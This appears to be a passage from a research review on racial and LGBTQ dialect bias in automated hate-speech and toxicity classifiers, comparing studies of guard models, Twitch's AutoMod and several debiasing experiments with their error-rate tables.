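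Chance and Chang added a sentence to the hate policy for ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for identifying reclaimed texts, a measure that combines precision and catch rate, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, one of the largest gains in the study. But being more lenient is enough to raise this score, because about 59% of the texts are reclaimed. A program that labeled every text as reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74.

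The added sentence seems mostly to have made both kinds of text less likely to be flagged. It lowered the probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For texts with the n-word, the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, which is nearly the same as raising the threshold for all of them. A website that made this change would leave up more friendly posts but also more abuse.

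Chance and Chang treated the policies of WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 as fixed, so they could do nothing comparable with those models in this study. Operators can, however, rewrite Llama Guard's policy.

### Queer speech and a service in use

The same problem affects LGBTQ people. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn and colleagues tested classifiers and language models on texts in which gender-queer authors used slurs without hostility. According to the summary in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the models disproportionately flagged these texts as harmful, even when given information about the author's identity.

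Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored tweets by prominent American drag queens with a widely used toxicity service and compared the scores by account. They found that a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* explains their idea of "mock impoliteness", in which friends trade insults as a way of coping with hostility from others. These scores measure general toxicity, and a drag queen who swears a lot may be ruder than a white nationalist who doesn't. The comparison shows that a toxicity score is a poor substitute for an identity hate label, because polite racism scores low on toxicity.

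Most of these studies test classifiers outside the websites that use them. But Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, on the site itself. They set up private streams, had automated accounts send messages to the chat, and recorded which messages got through.

Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. To test this, researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. One of them was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way".

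These rates apply only to sentences built around phrases likely to trigger the filter. AutoMod blocked about 16% of the harmless messages in the study's four larger collections. The researchers say the 20 phrases are not slurs, although at least one contained the b-word, so the test mostly covers mentions of groups and only partly covers reclaimed slurs.

Another experiment shows how much AutoMod relies on slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that it had let through and replaced the name of the group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all of them. Across the four collections, it caught only 22% of hateful messages, and it also blocked friendly uses of certain words.

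Many messages with the n-word disappeared without a record before reaching AutoMod, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removes them across the whole site. If so, a Black streamer whose viewers use the word as a greeting can't allow it by changing the channel's settings. Twitch may reasonably prefer this because harassers also flood streams with the word, but a site-wide block would contradict the exception in its written rules.

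### Using the author's identity

The raters' answers depended on information about the author that a classifier lacks. They would report 54% of the n-word texts if an outsider had written them and 24% if a Black author had. Raters changed their answer depending on the author about 56 percentage points more often for texts that quoted the n-word than for texts that discussed Black identity, though this estimate is based on only six people.

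A website could try to guess which groups its users belong to from their profiles, locations, contacts or dialect. The rater study argues against this because it would support surveillance. A website that guesses which of its users are gay creates, without their consent, a list that could leak or that a government could demand. Some of the people on it will not have told their families.

The guesses would also be wrong in predictable ways. Many Black Americans don't write in AAE, so a system that judged by dialect would treat them as outsiders and remove their posts. A racist who imitated AAE to mock its speakers might be treated as Black and left alone. Asking users to state their identity avoids the guesswork, but anyone can lie, and people would have to tell a company their race or sexuality to talk as they normally do.

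Even correct information about the author would not be enough. The raters would still report about a quarter of the n-word texts if they knew the author was Black, and Dorn and colleagues' models flagged harmless texts despite having such information. People can also disagree about who belongs to the group, as the trans interviewee's view of the f-word shows.

Some useful context doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sexuality. Two people who have exchanged friendly messages for years are probably not harassing each other, and a reply of "lol love you" is good evidence that the recipient took no offence. Websites already have this information, but using it means examining more of people's conversations.

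Chance and Chang recommend that websites send posts to human reviewers when the meaning depends on who is speaking, and give the affected communities a say in the policy. A reviewer can read the whole conversation, which the raters in these studies could not. But the rater study suggests that two reviewers from the same community might well decide differently.

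## Experiments that retrain classifiers to reduce the gap

Human reviewers can correct a classifier's mistakes on individual posts, but the classifier remains just as likely to flag the next one. Several research teams have instead retrained classifiers to treat AAE more fairly. They changed the labels, the training examples or the training objective and measured the effect, so their experiments also test where the gap comes from.

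A smaller gap after retraining doesn't prove that the researchers found its cause. Anything that makes a classifier more lenient towards AAE lowers its false positive rate there, and may also let through more real attacks.

### Hiding dialect from the classifier

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to stop a classifier from using dialect. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to predict whether the tweet is abusive. An adversary uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE, with inferred dialect as the label.

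After ordinary training, the researchers alternate between two steps. First they train the adversary to recognise AAE. Then they adjust the encoder and the classifier to make this sum as small as possible:

0.05 × (error on the abuse labels) + 0.95 × (penalty when the adversary's guess departs from 50%)

If the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, the numbers should contain little trace of dialect for the classifier to use.

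The table gives false positive rates on AAE before and after retraining. The held-out tweets come from the same collection as the training data. Xia and colleagues took the 20,000 general tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' archive and assumed they were harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Hate, before | Hate, after | Offensive or abusive, before | Offensive or abusive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
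| Founta's tweets | Held-out | 3.23% | 2.60% | 20.94% | 17.69% |
| Founta's tweets | General | 5.03% | 4.52% | 16.44% | 14.29% |
| Davidson's tweets | Held-out | 0.70% | 2.06% | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| Davidson's tweets | General | 0.28% | 0.83% | 23.68% | 24.34% |

With Founta's data, the hate rate fell by about a fifth on the held-out tweets and a tenth on the general ones, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. Xia and colleagues give no false positive rates for white-aligned English, so it is unclear how much the gap between dialects narrowed, if at all.

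With Davidson's data, the hate rate roughly tripled, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7%. Xia and colleagues point out that raters had called 97% of the held-out AAE tweets hateful or offensive, which left only 49 that the method could have helped with. That doesn't explain why the classifier labelled about 110 more of the general tweets as hate than before. A classifier trained on Davidson's tweets tends to label AAE as offensive, so hiding the dialect may have removed a reason to choose "offensive" over "hate".

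The experiment is a weak test of cause because most of the dialect information remained. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points, and with further training the classifier got much worse. That decline would be expected if the labels depend on dialect. Raters had called 71% of the held-out AAE tweets in Founta's collection hateful or abusive, so a classifier that ignored dialect would match their labels less well.

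### Removing examples or changing labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, by Zhou, Sap and colleagues, compares several changes to training against a change to the labels. It merges Founta's hateful and abusive labels, so all its results are for general toxicity.

One method trains the full classifier alongside a small model whose only input is a tweet's dialect probabilities. The small model accounts for the link between dialect and toxicity, so learning that link helps the full classifier less during training. The researchers discard the small model afterward. Other methods keep only a third of the training tweets. AFLite drops tweets whose labels simple classifiers predict easily, and another filter keeps the tweets whose labels were hardest for the classifier to learn.

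To relabel tweets, the researchers gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If raters had called a tweet toxic but a classifier labelled its translation non-toxic, the researchers changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. One such tweet begins "I can't stand a bad texter bruh". This method resembles telling raters which dialect they are reading, except that a program makes the correction.

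| Training | False positive rate on AAE | F1, all tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.8% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of tweets | 16.7% | 92.2 | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite third | 16.8% | 91.9 | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 92.6 | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 91.6 | 10.6% | 6.9% |

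The last two columns are flag rates on a separate set of 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race. Zhou and colleagues give no false positive rate for white-aligned English either.

Relabelling changed only 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that raters had called toxic, yet it cut the AAE false positive rate by a quarter and reduced the ratio of flag rates between African American and white authors from 1.74 to 1.53. Training on the hardest third lowered the AAE false positive rate almost as much but raised that ratio to 1.84, so an improvement on one set of tweets may not help the people a website flags. The drop in the ratio after relabelling is also based on few tweets. If African American authors wrote 9% of the 12,000 tweets, matching their share of the participants, the classifier flagged about 22 fewer of their tweets after relabelling.

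This is fairly good evidence that raters' labels cause part of the gap. When the researchers read 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% of the changes on average. Still, changing any 954 toxic AAE tweets to non-toxic would make a classifier more lenient towards AAE, so relabeling the same number at random would be a useful control. GPT-3's translations also replace words, such as the n-word with "guy" in one tweet, so the experiment corrects for a slur as well as for grammar and spelling.

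The 0.7-point loss in F1 is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't correct the test labels. If raters wrongly called a tweet toxic, a classifier that labels it non-toxic is scored as missing a toxic tweet. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method on a real website, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE.

### A second classifier for AAE

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, by Halevy, Harris and colleagues, left the general classifier unchanged and added a specialised one to check some of its decisions. The general classifier, a BERT model, judges each tweet first. If it flags the tweet and the dialect model gives an AAE score of at least 0.6, the specialised classifier makes the final decision. Otherwise, the general classifier's decision stands.

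To build the specialised classifier, the researchers first trained BERT to fill in missing words in unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it would learn the dialect. They then trained it on the AAE tweets in the labelled collections.

This design can clear an AAE tweet that the first classifier flagged, but it can't flag one that the first classifier cleared. Compared with the first classifier alone, it can therefore only lower false positives on AAE and only raise the number of missed attacks. Halevy and colleagues measured both, for both dialects:

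| Label | Classifier | False positives, AAE | False positives, white-aligned | Missed, AAE | Missed, white-aligned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | BERT alone | 3.5% | 2.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% | 94.3% |
| Hate | With AAE classifier | 0.8% | 2.1% | 79.5% | 54.9% | 94.2% |
| Toxic | BERT alone | 30.0% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 15.6% | 91.5% |
| Toxic | With AAE classifier | 27.7% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 15.2% | 91.4% |

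For the hate label, the false positive rate on AAE tweets fell by about three-quarters, but the share of hateful AAE tweets that the classifier missed rose from half to four-fifths. The ratio of flag rates between the dialects went from 1.23 to 0.45, so the gap reversed. Overall accuracy barely changed because AAE tweets make up only 5% of the collection, so someone checking only accuracy for a website would not notice the change.

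The specialised classifier probably had too few examples. Only about 490 AAE tweets in the collection have a hate label, and about 390 of those would have been available for training. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

The value of this tradeoff depends on how common hate is. Suppose 50 of 10,000 AAE posts are hateful and these error rates hold. BERT alone would catch 24 of them and wrongly flag 348 harmless posts. With the second classifier, the system would catch 10 and wrongly flag 80. It would make 268 fewer false alarms but miss 14 more hateful posts, some of which presumably attack Black people. A website could make a similar tradeoff by raising its threshold for AAE, so the second classifier is an improvement only if it misses fewer hateful posts than a higher threshold would at the same false positive rate.

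Halevy and colleagues count a higher miss rate on AAE as a good sign, since raters call too much AAE toxic and a fair classifier should disagree with them. To check, they read the 17 AAE tweets that the toxicity version got wrong in one run. Ten were tweets that raters called toxic and the classifier missed. The researchers thought the raters were wrong about five of those ten and that two were unclear.

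The other three were toxic, and the dialect model had misclassified them as AAE. Two attacked Black people, including one that used a slur and told Haitians to kill themselves. The general classifier had flagged both, but the specialised one did not. The researchers didn't check the hate label the same way, though its miss rate rose far more.

The same paper tested MinDiff, a method that penalises a classifier when its scores depend on dialect. The averages imply that the hate classifier trained this way flagged every tweet in six of ten training runs and none in the other four. Its error rates were the same for both dialects, but it could not distinguish hateful tweets from others.

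### Fewer false alarms without more misses

A classifier can avoid the trade-off if it gets better at telling harmless AAE from abuse. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained one encoder to recognise AAE as well as offensive posts, instead of hiding dialect from it. They hoped it would learn to tell AAE and offensive language apart. In another version, the encoder learned five related labels, including whether a post targets a social group and whether its author belongs to that group.

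The results below are for offensiveness, not identity hate.

| What the classifier learned | False positives, AAE | False positives, other text | Caught, AAE | Caught, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Five labels | 33.1% | 18.1% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Five labels and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% | 93.5% | 89.6% |

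Every later version produced fewer false alarms on AAE than the first and caught more offensive posts. The best one wasn't trained to recognise dialect, so learning features such as whether a post targets a group seems to have helped more than learning its dialect. F1 for offensiveness rose slightly, from 0.875 to 0.882.

The gap remained large, however, and there was no progress on the label closest to identity hate, which records whether a post targets a group. For that label, Spliethöver and colleagues report F1 averaged over posts that do and don't target a group. It was 0.108 lower for AAE than for other text at the start, and 0.107 to 0.118 lower in the other versions.

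### Whether fixes for identity terms help

Unitary trained Detoxify's "unbiased" model to reduce errors on comments that mention identity groups, rather than the gap between dialects. The model learns to predict which groups a comment mentions as well as whether the comment is abusive, and mistakes about toxicity count for more in training when a comment mentions a group. Unitary lists nine group labels, including "muslim", "black" and "female", but none for a dialect. Mistakes on an AAE comment that mentions no group, such as one about the weather, therefore get no extra weight.

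The evidence on whether the unbiased Detoxify model narrows the dialect gap is mixed, and covers only general toxicity. In Resende and colleagues' regression on tweets, the coefficient for AAE tweets fell from 0.126 with the original Detoxify to 0.076 with the unbiased model. But in the spoken interviews, the coefficient for AAE expressions rose from 0.175 to 0.213. The coefficient for swear words in tweets also rose, from 0.95 to 1.28.

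Even a clear improvement would not show that the special training caused it, because the two models also differ in their training comments and underlying language models. Running the unbiased model on Ghimire's 20,000 tweets would at least show whether its identity attack score has a gap like the original's.

*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) offers a cleaner comparison. Its system selects some words from each tweet and predicts toxicity from those words alone. A second predictor uses the same words but is also given the group the tweet belongs to. If knowing the group improves the prediction, the selected words must signal toxicity differently in different groups, and training pushes the system to select other words.

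The researchers grouped the tweets by whether they contained identity terms, slurs or swear words, and separately by inferred dialect. They used Founta's tweet dataset and merged its hateful and abusive labels.

| Training | False positives, identity mentions | False positives, AAE | F1, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.4% | 16.9% | 91.7 |
| Groups based on words | 3.4% | 19.6% | 91.0 |
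| Groups based on dialect | 3.4% | 14.0% | 91.0 |

Training on word groups more than halved the errors on identity mentions but increased the errors on African American English (AAE), so a fix for identity terms can fail to reduce errors on dialect. Training on dialect groups, with the same data, classifier and method, reduced both kinds of error.

Chuang and colleagues don't report how much toxic AAE the dialect version missed, but their figures allow an estimate. F1 on AAE fell from 95.9 to 93.1 even though there were fewer false positives, so the dialect version must have caught a smaller share of the toxic AAE tweets. That share fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points for any mix of toxic and harmless tweets that fits the figures.

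Halevy and colleagues found a similar result for the hate label when they tested a method that stops a classifier from relying too heavily on group identifiers. They applied it to terms including the n-word. False positives fell from 2.4% to 1.1% for white-aligned English but only from 3.5% to 2.9% for AAE. The ratio of hate flags between the dialects rose from 1.23 to 1.68, and the classifier missed more hate in both.

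A remedy that works for one identity term may not work for another. In Goyal and colleagues' study, the classifier trained on African American raters' answers did better on "muslim" than the one trained on the "neither" pool's answers, but worse on "gay" and "queer".

### Adding dialect to the training data

In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether a shortage of dialect text could produce a gap without biased labels. They retrained the small language model behind NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter, on their paired prompts. Each dialect version kept the label of its standard English original, so no rater could misjudge the dialect.

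When the filter was trained on standard English alone, its false positive rate for the five dialects differed from its standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points, mostly because it flagged too many harmless dialect prompts. Training it on equal shares of all six varieties reduced the difference to zero. The filter caught harmful prompts equally well in both cases, and mean accuracy rose from 95% to 100%.

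Making dialect text 1% of the training data, or roughly 40 prompts across five dialects, was enough to reduce the average difference to 0.12 points. At 0.5%, the average difference was 5.2 points, though this varied widely between runs.

These results support Ghimire's suggestion that dialects' rarity in the training data contributes to the gap, but retraining probably won't work as well elsewhere. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, so the filter may have learned to tell the two sources apart, which is much easier than telling a friendly use of the n-word from a hostile one. The dialect text was also machine-written, and the filter has no hate label.

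Other recent studies fine-tune models on related tasks. Dorn et al. report that dialect-aware fine-tuning made emotion detection fairer on text with many AAE features, without major new errors on other text. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) examines the character traits that models associate with people who write tweets. Fine-tuning models to treat both dialects alike reduced the overall bias, but differences remained between individual tweets with the same intent. A guard model retrained this way could score two dialects equally on average and still flag one person's greeting but not another's.
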